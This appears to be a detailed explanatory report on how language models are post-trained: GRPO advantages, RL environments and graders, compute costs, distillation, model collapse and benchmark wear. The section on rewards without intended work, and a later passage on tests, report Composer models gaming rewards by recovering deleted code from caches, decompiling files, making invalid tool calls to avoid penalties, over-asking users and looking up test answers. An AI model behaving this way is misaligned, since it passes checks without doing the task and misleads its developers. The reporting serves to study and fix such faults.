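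If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The update makes every token in the successes more likely and every token in the failures less likely. Some of those tokens were irrelevant to the result, but over thousands of groups of attempts, the useful ones appear more often in successes.

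Clipping keeps each update small. With ε at 0.2, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% in a successful attempt or fallen by 20% in a failed one. *WildTrace* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with groups of eight, used a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.272. The higher upper limit, which the Olmo team also favoured, lets training raise the probability of promising tokens faster.

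### Why the starting model matters

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one success in about 8% of its groups (1 − 0.99⁸). At a success rate of 10%, the figure is about 57%. A better base model or more fine-tuning can therefore make RL several times as productive without any change to the RL. The developer could also use larger groups. With 64 attempts, about 47% of groups would contain a success even at a 1% success rate, but generating them would take eight times as much compute.

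Problems that are too easy are equally useless, because a group of eight successes has no differences to learn from. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the team had the starting model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than five times. During RL, the software dropped any group whose attempts all got the same reward and drew new prompts to replace it.

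### Corrections to the standard formula

Both divisions in GRPO have side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division triples the advantages when one attempt in eight succeeds, but only doubles them when half do.

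The effect is worse when the reward includes small bonuses. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because they were slightly wordier. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, as if half had failed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, gives this as the reason for leaving the division out. The Olmo team left it out too.

Dividing by each attempt's length penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Cursor removed this division, and the Olmo team averaged over all the tokens in a batch instead. Cursor kept the KL term, while the Olmo team dropped it to allow larger changes and saw no instability as a result.

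### What an environment contains and who builds it

An environment has a task prompt, a starting state, a set of tools and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward. For a programming task, the starting state is usually a copy of a software project inside an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, and the grader then tests the result. Cursor runs each of its tasks in a small virtual machine with the same tools as its product, and keeps a separate copy of its production servers so that those tools behave as they do for customers.

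*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers turn existing code into tasks. A public project called SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 software projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate, and a program ran the tests before and after the human programmers' fix. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and the tests that had already passed still did. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the proposed changes.

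Since so few real changes qualify, developers also create faults on purpose. SWE-smith, another public project, has a model introduce subtle errors into working code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes "feature deletion", in which an agent removes a feature from a working project and the model in training has to rebuild it. The project's existing tests grade the result. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

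Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 young companies that sell environments to AI laboratories. Some hire programmers to copy popular websites so models can practise ordering food or filling in forms. For specialist subjects, laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals as contractors to design tasks, write example solutions and define success.

### How graders work

The Olmo team used a different grader for each kind of task.

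| Task | Grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program compares the final answer with a reference, allowing for equivalent forms | 0 or 1 |
| Programming | A program runs test cases | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) |
| Precise instructions | A function checks each constraint | 1 only if the answer meets all of them |
| Chat | Another model scores the answer, sometimes against a reference | 0 to 1 |

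A model also wrote many of the programming tests. For several datasets, it rewrote each problem, solved it and wrote test cases. The team kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and then deleted the tests the solution failed. Deleting those tests assumes that the solution is right and the tests are wrong, which is not always true.

For work with no single right answer, graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Kourabi and Patel report that people still wrote most rubrics at the start of 2026, though some companies were trying to have models write them.

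Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication to its reward for correct code. It also subtracts a penalty for effort that rises steeply at first and then levels off, so an unnecessary step lowers the reward more on an easy task than on one that already takes hundreds of steps.

A single score at the end gives little guidance when an attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, one invalid tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of available tools, where the model had made a mistake, and measured how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. It then trained the model, for that step only, to give similar probabilities without the hint.

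### Generating attempts and updating the model

Each RL step includes generating text and updating the model, and generation uses chips less efficiently. The update resembles ordinary training, in which a chip processes all the tokens of a text at once. Generation produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. Memory speed therefore limits generation, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

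Developers usually use separate chips to generate attempts and to update the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the team used 20 servers for generating and eight for updating. Even so, the updating servers spent 75% of their time waiting, or about a fifth of the run's total chip time.

Attempts also differ greatly in length. Olmo's averaged 14,628 tokens, but some reached the limit of about 32,000. Waiting for the longest attempt in each batch before starting the next batch would have wasted up to 54% of the compute used to generate attempts, so the team's software started a new attempt whenever one finished. Together with other improvements, this cut a training run for the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to six.

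Most large RL runs now generate attempts and train on them at the same time, so the model that generates an attempt may be a few updates older than the one that learns from it. Too large a gap makes training unstable. To keep the gap small, Cursor sends new parameters to the generating chips even in the middle of an attempt. According to Kourabi and Patel, this technique can double the number of updates in a given time.

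The two sets of chips can also produce different results from the same model. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the probability the update relies on. For Composer 2, Cursor recorded which experts processed each token during generation and reused nearly all of those assignments in the update.

### How much compute RL now uses

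In 2022, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. Estimates for more recent models vary widely. Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba's post-training compute for its Qwen models at around 5% of pre-training, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably below 5%. They also claim that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its main releases from o1 to GPT-5, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. Neither they nor the companies have published figures that would let outsiders check these claims.

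Cursor has made the strongest public claim about the amount of compute used in post-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on the same base model it had used for Composer 1, and that the compute for post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into RL and additional training, including continued pre-training, on top of Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 itself, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the base model had taken.

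Cursor made these statements about its own products without giving FLOP counts, and it does not name the base model for Composer 1.5. It also started from existing models, so it could put its whole budget into later stages. Its ratio shows that a developer can productively use that much post-training compute, but laboratories that pre-train their own models may divide their compute quite differently.

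A 2026 run at Reflection AI, an American developer, gives a better idea of absolute scale. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that the company trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, by RL for four weeks on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips. That is about 7 million chip-hours, 2.5 times the figure DeepSeek reported for V3 in 2024, and the chips were much faster. The run generated over 100 million attempts in nearly a million environments, so each attempt took about four chip-minutes on average.

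### New ability or better aim

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If RL only improves reliability, the average score should rise while this best-of-many score stays flat. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites several studies that argue RL only improves reliability, some of which also find that it makes outputs less varied.

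In Cursor's results, by contrast, both scores rose throughout Composer 2's RL run, on held-out tasks as well as on its internal benchmark. Cursor concludes that RL widened the range of problems the model could solve.

The result does not settle the question, because it depends on the number of attempts. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%, so the best-of-16 score jumps even though the original model could already produce the solution. For someone using the model, the difference between one success in 1,000 and one in ten may matter more than whether the ability is new.

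More evidence comes from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, applied its own RL to a version of Kimi K2.7 that had already been through extensive RL. Cognition's model scored 81.5% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K2.7 Code. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition designed, the scores were 42.3% and 30.1%. The team argues that these gains count against a "post-training ceiling". They do show that a model can still improve with more RL after one developer has trained it extensively, but the larger gain came on a test that reflects Cognition's own idea of good programming.

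RL can also improve skills outside the training tasks. Reflection reports that Beam's browsing scores rose during a phase with no browsing tasks. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If RL does build new abilities, it must therefore do so through this kind of transfer, where practice on solvable problems makes harder ones occasionally solvable.

### How predictable the gains are

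Scaling laws forecast the loss of a large pre-training run from smaller ones. The evidence that RL improves as predictably is much weaker. A success rate cannot pass 100%, so any curve fitted to it must eventually flatten, and the developer needs to know where. Cursor describes the improvement from its 20-fold increase as predictable, but its announcement of Composer 1.5 gives no formula or forecast made in advance. Reflection reports only that Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended.

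Olmo's published scores show that progress can be uneven. The instruction-following score rose by about 1.8 points per 100 steps over the first 750 steps and by about 1.3 after that. The mathematics score rose slightly faster in the second period than in the first, and the programming score stopped improving. A forecast based on any one of these tests would have been wrong about the others. Ettinger and colleagues stopped at 2,300 steps because they ran out of compute, and they believe a longer run would have helped.

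A measurement taken before RL can still help predict the results of RL. In Cursor's test of three amounts of continued pre-training, the version with the lowest loss after fine-tuning also earned the highest reward after a fixed number of RL steps. This evidence consists of only three data points from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Rewards without the intended work

RL strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, even if the developer did not intend it. Earning rewards in unintended ways is called reward hacking. Cursor's staff found two cases in Composer 2.5 with the help of AI monitoring tools. While rebuilding deleted features, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's description. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct software it was supposed to write from scratch. Both solutions could pass the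 tests.

Cursor also trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users, which removes the need for artificial tasks but exposes more of the system to this problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases. The system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the bad reward. The engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask users more and more questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

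The grader is sometimes wrong. *Arctic-SWE*, a paper from the data company Snowflake, reports an audit of three public sets of programming tasks. For nearly a third of the tasks, the grader accepted an incorrect fix. Training on filtered or repaired tasks gave better results in controlled comparisons.

The software around the model can also reward mistakes. When a model writes a malformed tool call, many RL systems repair it and continue, so any reward the attempt later earns also reinforces the mistake. Snowflake ran 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public RL systems, and most of the calls still ran. In longer training with an adapted public recipe, a small model reached about 70% reward on 160 practice tasks and then collapsed. Once Snowflake ended attempts at the first invalid call and checked the model's raw output, the reward held at around 80%.

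### Lost variety and lost skills

A model's outputs may also converge on a few approaches, because each update makes successful attempts more likely. Pan and colleagues name this loss of variety as one of the two main problems in long RL runs, along with numerical errors that build up. Less variety also slows learning, because eight nearly identical attempts tend to earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

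The cause is hard to identify from a finished model because fine-tuning and preference training can also narrow outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) looks for the cause by comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including six that went straight from the base model to RL.

Skills that nobody rewards can decline. During RL, Olmo's score for recalling facts fell from 37.0 to 30.9 and its chat score fell from 78.6 to 69.1 (see the table at the start of this section). Chance is unlikely to explain these drops, because repeated tests of the same model typically vary by only about 0.2 points on the fact test and 1.2 on the chat test. Chat prompts made up about a fifth of the RL data, which suggests that a skill can decline even when the training data includes it. Composer 2 also developed unwanted behaviors during RL, such as writing long passages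 of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added new rewards to correct them.

### Human decisions and waiting times

People decide which tasks to include, how to grade them and how much each kind of reward should count. The Olmo team could not test every combination, so it ran RL on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, tried most changes to the algorithm on mathematics alone, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mixture for the 32-billion-parameter one. Testing alone took 10–20% of the compute while the team was developing its recipe.

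Choosing a checkpoint also involves judgement. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team compared several learning rates on benchmarks, then questioned the best candidates and read their answers. The team averaged the parameters of two of them to make the final version. For Composer 2, Cursor's researchers watched for new behaviours during the run and decided which to reward or penalise.

The wait for results ranges from hours to weeks. Reflection's main run lasted four weeks and the faster version of Olmo's smaller run took six days, whereas Cursor can turn user reactions into a new checkpoint in about five hours. Cursor tests each checkpoint for regressions before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, this kind of training increased the share of the model's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Such quick feedback depends on short tasks, where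 users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect less frequent but clearer feedback as agents take on longer jobs and users check on them only every few hours.

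## How later stages and earlier models feed back into training

Developers use the output of late training stages to change earlier ones, and they use finished models to build new ones. Feedback within one model's training can take only hours, as when Cursor turns user reactions into a new checkpoint. Feedback between models takes months, because the developer has to finish one model before using it to build the next.

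| What returns | Inside one model's training | From one model to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Text and scores | The model grades its own attempts | A finished model writes, filters or grades training data |
| Skills | Specialist versions teach one combined model | A large model teaches a smaller one |
| Parameters | Trial runs branch from one checkpoint | Several releases start from one base model |
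| Test results and user reactions | New tasks and rewards during the run | New data, tests and environments |
| Labour | Agents watch the run | An older model sets up practice environments |

### Finished models as writers and graders

To make training data with a finished model, a developer collects prompts, has the model answer them, discards answers that fail a check and trains the next model on the rest. The Olmo team did this for fine-tuning with other developers' models, and OpenAI does it with its own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates an odd verbal habit, describes how answers that models wrote during reinforcement learning became supervised fine-tuning data. For pre-training, developers usually have the model rewrite or filter web pages.

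A model can also grade its own attempts during training. For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes pairing prompts with rubrics, which the model uses to score its answers. DeepSeek did this instead of training a separate reward model like InstructGPT's. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that the method gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. But a model that misunderstands a subject may make the same mistake in grading as in answering.

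### Distillation from a teacher's text

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. This requires only the text, so a developer can distil a competitor's model without seeing its parameters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax, a Chinese competitor, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Independent evidence of this kind of copying is harder to find. Testers noticed that GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

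A developer that can read the teacher's token probabilities can teach more with each token. An example text only shows which token came next, while the probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the usual loss at one position in the text:

ℓ = −Σₐ q(a) ln π(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's. H(q) measures how uncertain the teacher is and doesn't depend on the student. Training therefore lowers the second term, the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

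The strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. Song and Zheng describe a 2025 scaling study that trained students of various sizes on ordinary web text, with teachers of varying quality. For a given student and number of tokens, improving the teacher helped up to a point, then made the student worse. Training the student for longer changed which teacher was best. A large teacher also uses compute that the developer could have used to train the student for longer.

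### Distillation on the student's own answers

A student model trained only on a teacher's text gets no training on its own mistakes. If it takes a wrong step early in a solution, it must continue from a position the teacher would not have reached. According to a 2011 result that Song and Zheng cite, a small error rate at each step can, in the worst case, make the total error grow with the square of the answer's length. Doubling the length would then quadruple the total error.

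On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student generate the answers and the teacher score them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher processes the answer once to compute the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. Each token gets a score of ln(q/π), where q is the teacher's probability and π is the student's, and the developer applies the same kind of update as in reinforcement learning. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. In GRPO, by contrast, every token in an attempt shares one score, even if only one of them caused the failure.

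On average, these scores lower the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π‖q) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/q(a))

The two divergences lead to different compromises when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. In this invented example, the teacher assigns equally high probability to two tokens and very low probability to a third.

| | Good token 1 | Bad token | Good token 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
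| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Student that commits | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student that spreads out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads out its probability, even though that student picks the bad token a third of the time, because forward KL mainly penalizes low probability on tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL is lower for the student that concentrates its probability on one good token. A developer can use either loss on either kind of text, but reverse KL is a common choice for the student's own answers.

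On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a model-training service, quotes figures from Alibaba for a Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that fine-tuning on more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to produce that text is included. The estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher, though a developer can use one teacher for many students.

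The method also needs a student that is already fairly good. The teacher scores only the tokens the student generates, so training does little to directly encourage tokens that the teacher rates highly but the student almost never produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes the student on teacher-written text first. The teacher's scores can also be poor guidance after the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made.

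### Distillation inside a single model's training

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine several versions of V4 into a single student model. It trained separate specialists by fine-tuning and then GRPO, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It also trained versions with different length penalties, so that the final model could reason briefly or at length. Distillation replaced a stage used for the previous model, V3.2, in which DeepSeek mixed all the tasks in one reinforcement learning run. The K2-Horizon team pursued the same aim by directly combining the parameters of five specialists. Neither approach guarantees that every skill survives, and Song and Zheng warn that good specialists do not automatically produce a student with all their strengths.

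A model can be its own teacher if the developer gives it extra information. When Cursor inserted hints into Composer 2.5's attempts, the copy of the model that saw the hint was the teacher, and the copy without it was the student. Cursor added the resulting distillation loss to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, so the model still learned from the outcome of the whole task.

### One base model for several releases

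A developer can start a new release from an existing base model, which saves the cost of another pre-training run. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the company had first compared candidate base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently it could serve them.

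For its next model, Cursor is replacing the base with a much larger model. It is training this model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using ten times as much total compute. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) said Cursor made the change because it wanted to control every part of training and to make a model that was good at more than code.

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer prioritizing later stages over a bigger base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques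 for training models to reason made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these techniques could cut pre-training compute tenfold and reach the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

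According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because doing so would have taken too long. Post-training a larger model takes more compute for trial runs, and scaling up post-training also requires practice tasks that OpenAI had not yet prepared. Meanwhile, competitors were gaining on OpenAI. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it used for GPT-4.5.

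The argument depends on outside estimates of compute, and the size of the saving varies with the benchmark. It fits Kourabi and Patel's claim about OpenAI's long reuse of GPT-4o, which is also unconfirmed. Epoch AI did not expect the pattern to last, citing an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months, and any further increase would raise the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders need an estimate of its training compute to test the prediction.

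### Users and test results

Cursor has described its feedback process in unusual detail. Robinson divides it into an outer loop, where the company learns what the model should do better, and an inner loop, where it trains the model to make those improvements.

The outer loop starts with a release. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and leave comments, and Cursor sorts the complaints by type of weakness. Its engineers use the model all day and report faults. The company also gives different checkpoints to different groups of users to see which they prefer. The team then turns recurring weaknesses into tests and practice tasks. In one kind of test, the model gets the logs, chat messages and documents from a real outage and has to find the cause that Cursor's engineers found.

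In the inner loop, the team trains a checkpoint on the new tasks, tests it and adjusts the tasks or rewards. The team makes some of these adjustments during the run. For example, in the later part of Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor gave more weight to tasks on which earlier attempts had taken many turns or a lot of reasoning.

Cursor's real-time training turns user reactions directly into rewards, without anyone first writing a test. Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer a programming agent works on is fairly easy to copy, but the person directing the agent is not. Each five-hour cycle collects billions of tokens from user sessions. The signal is noisy, so the team needs large batches to make progress. The team also tries to train each checkpoint on its own sessions, because training on sessions from earlier checkpoints is more likely to push a behaviour past the point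 where it helps.

### Models that work on their successors

Before a programming model can practise on a software project, someone has to install the project and get it running. Jain, Warner and Zhai describe in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* how Cursor had Composer 1.5 do this for Composer 2. One agent explores the project, proposes ten commands that should work if the setup is right, and describes the output each should give. In the second stage, another agent receives three of the commands and tries to make them run. It can install missing software, write placeholder files or create fake database tables. The system then runs the commands and compares the results with the first agent's descriptions. If they don't match, the second stage starts again, and after five failures Cursor discards the project.

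In one trial on a large blockchain project, the first attempt failed to start a test application. On the second, the agent got it running by inventing a user account. Jain and colleagues expect Composer 2 to be better at setting up projects because it scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which includes setup tasks, while Composer 1.5 scored 47.9%. They do not report how many projects passed or how much the automatic setup improved Composer 2.

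Robinson describes two more ways Cursor's models help with training. The company makes smaller models from its latest release to act as judges and reward models for the next one, so a better release should lead to better graders. It has also given each member of its machine-learning team a group of agents that can launch, review and watch training runs from Slack. If the infrastructure fails, an agent can alert the researcher, who might otherwise not find out for hours that a run had stopped. Researchers still decide which problems are worth working on. Robinson expects this combination to speed up model development, but he gives no measurement of the speed-up.

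### Quirks that pass to the next model

The effects of a fault in one model's rewards can outlast the reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. With GPT-5.4, staff noticed that the words appeared mainly for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in other answers. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to be higher for answers that contained them.

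The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that reinforcement learning had generalised the habit. Some answers that mentioned creatures then entered the fine-tuning data, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many such answers. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy setting, it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress them.

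The investigation does not establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning data and how much from reinforcement learning, but it documents a feedback loop that continued from one model to the next before anyone understood the cause. Staff could easily find the goblins by searching for the word. A teacher model's factual errors and weak arguments can't be found that way, and a student model can learn its teacher's confident style without becoming equally accurate.

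### Repeated training on model output

Model collapse can build up over generations when each new model is trained on the previous one's output. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain fact, and each new model is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if none does, later models have no source for it.

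Whether collapse happens depends mainly on how much real data remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when every new generation trains only on synthetic data, and that it typically appears within a few generations when each round adds too little fresh real data. Adding synthetic data to the old real data, instead of replacing it, reduces the damage. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which are best known for making images, and found that output remained stable with 90% fresh data in every round.

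Theoretical results conflict on whether smaller amounts of real data prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of clean data stays high. It also cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real and synthetic data were mixed. Changing the training method can delay collapse. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to come from machine-written text. In its experiments, collapse began only after models had trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

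Checking the synthetic data also helps. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which training on synthetic data recovered its normal gains from scale when a reliable signal separated good outputs from bad ones. Developers who deliberately feed model outputs back into training usually take some precautions, such as checking answers with a program or another model, basing rewritten pages on real ones, and mixing synthetic text with natural text. These conditions are closer to the experiments that avoided collapse than to those that found it.

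*SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. Often none of these is true for a developer that downloads billions of pages from the open web, which is why it needs filters like DeepSeek's.

### Tests that wear out

Developers also have to keep replacing their tests. Robinson's rule of thumb is to replace a test when models' scores cluster around 90%, because it is then hard to tell which model is better, and he expects tests to become outdated faster as models improve. Scores can also cluster well below 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap between them was much wider on more varied tests, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

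Using the same test to choose between models also inflates the winner's score. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. A second test that the team did not use for the choice would reveal the difference.

Agents can also look up the answers. Cursor saw its models search a project's version history for the finished solution and look online for copies of public tests. It now removes the history before a run and limits which websites the agent can reach. Robinson reports that small changes like these noticeably altered scores. But programmers normally have both the history and the internet, so these restrictions make the test less like real work.

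Cursor's answer is CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two public tests, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor keeps adding harder tasks, and the third version involves more than twice as many files and lines as the first. Robinson says Cursor keeps the underlying code out of its training data. But the company used its internal code to help choose the base model for Composer 2 and to monitor continued pre-training, so its decisions may have favoured a model that does well on that code, even if the model never trained on it. Outsiders cannot check this because the tasks are private.

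## Where the compute, the money and the people go

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, usually costs much less than the work around it. Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share of research compute at three companies. Research compute includes experiments, synthetic data and final runs, but not the compute that serves customers.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
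|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs cost roughly $480 million at OpenAI, $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. People who discuss the cost of a frontier model, or legal thresholds for training compute, often count only the final run.

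### Where the totals come from

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared one year of each company's spending with the models it released in a year starting one quarter later, because developers pay for training some months before release.

The OpenAI figure is less direct. Epoch AI took its totals for the company's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion in all. Assuming one year would give a total of $4 billion, with final runs making up 12% of it, while three years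 would give $6 billion and 8%.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's cluster than about its training compute, so it based its cost estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. With every input at its high end, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. OpenAI's final runs therefore appear to be a minority of its research spending, even if the estimate is far from the true cost.

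### Turning FLOP into dollars

For most other models, Epoch AI starts from an estimate of training FLOP and converts it:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. An H800, the version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 25% utilization, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million at $2 an hour.

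RL uses chips less efficiently because it requires so much text generation. The table gives the cost of the same 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at lower utilization.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 million | $6.7 million |
| 20% | 4.2 million | $8.4 million |
| 10% | 8.4 million | $16.9 million |
| 5% | 16.9 million | $33.7 million |
| 1% | 84 million | $169 million |

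Denain and Wu are inconsistent about which of these rows apply to RL, giving 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. They use 15% to 35% throughout for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

The difference matters for any claim about how much post-training costs. Suppose RL accounts for 5% of a model's training FLOP, about what Kourabi and Patel estimated for all of post-training on Alibaba's Qwen models. If the rest of training runs at 25% utilization and RL at 5%, RL accounts for 21% of the cost. If RL runs at 1%, its share is 57%. A developer could accurately describe the same RL stage as small or large, depending on whether they measure it in FLOP or money.

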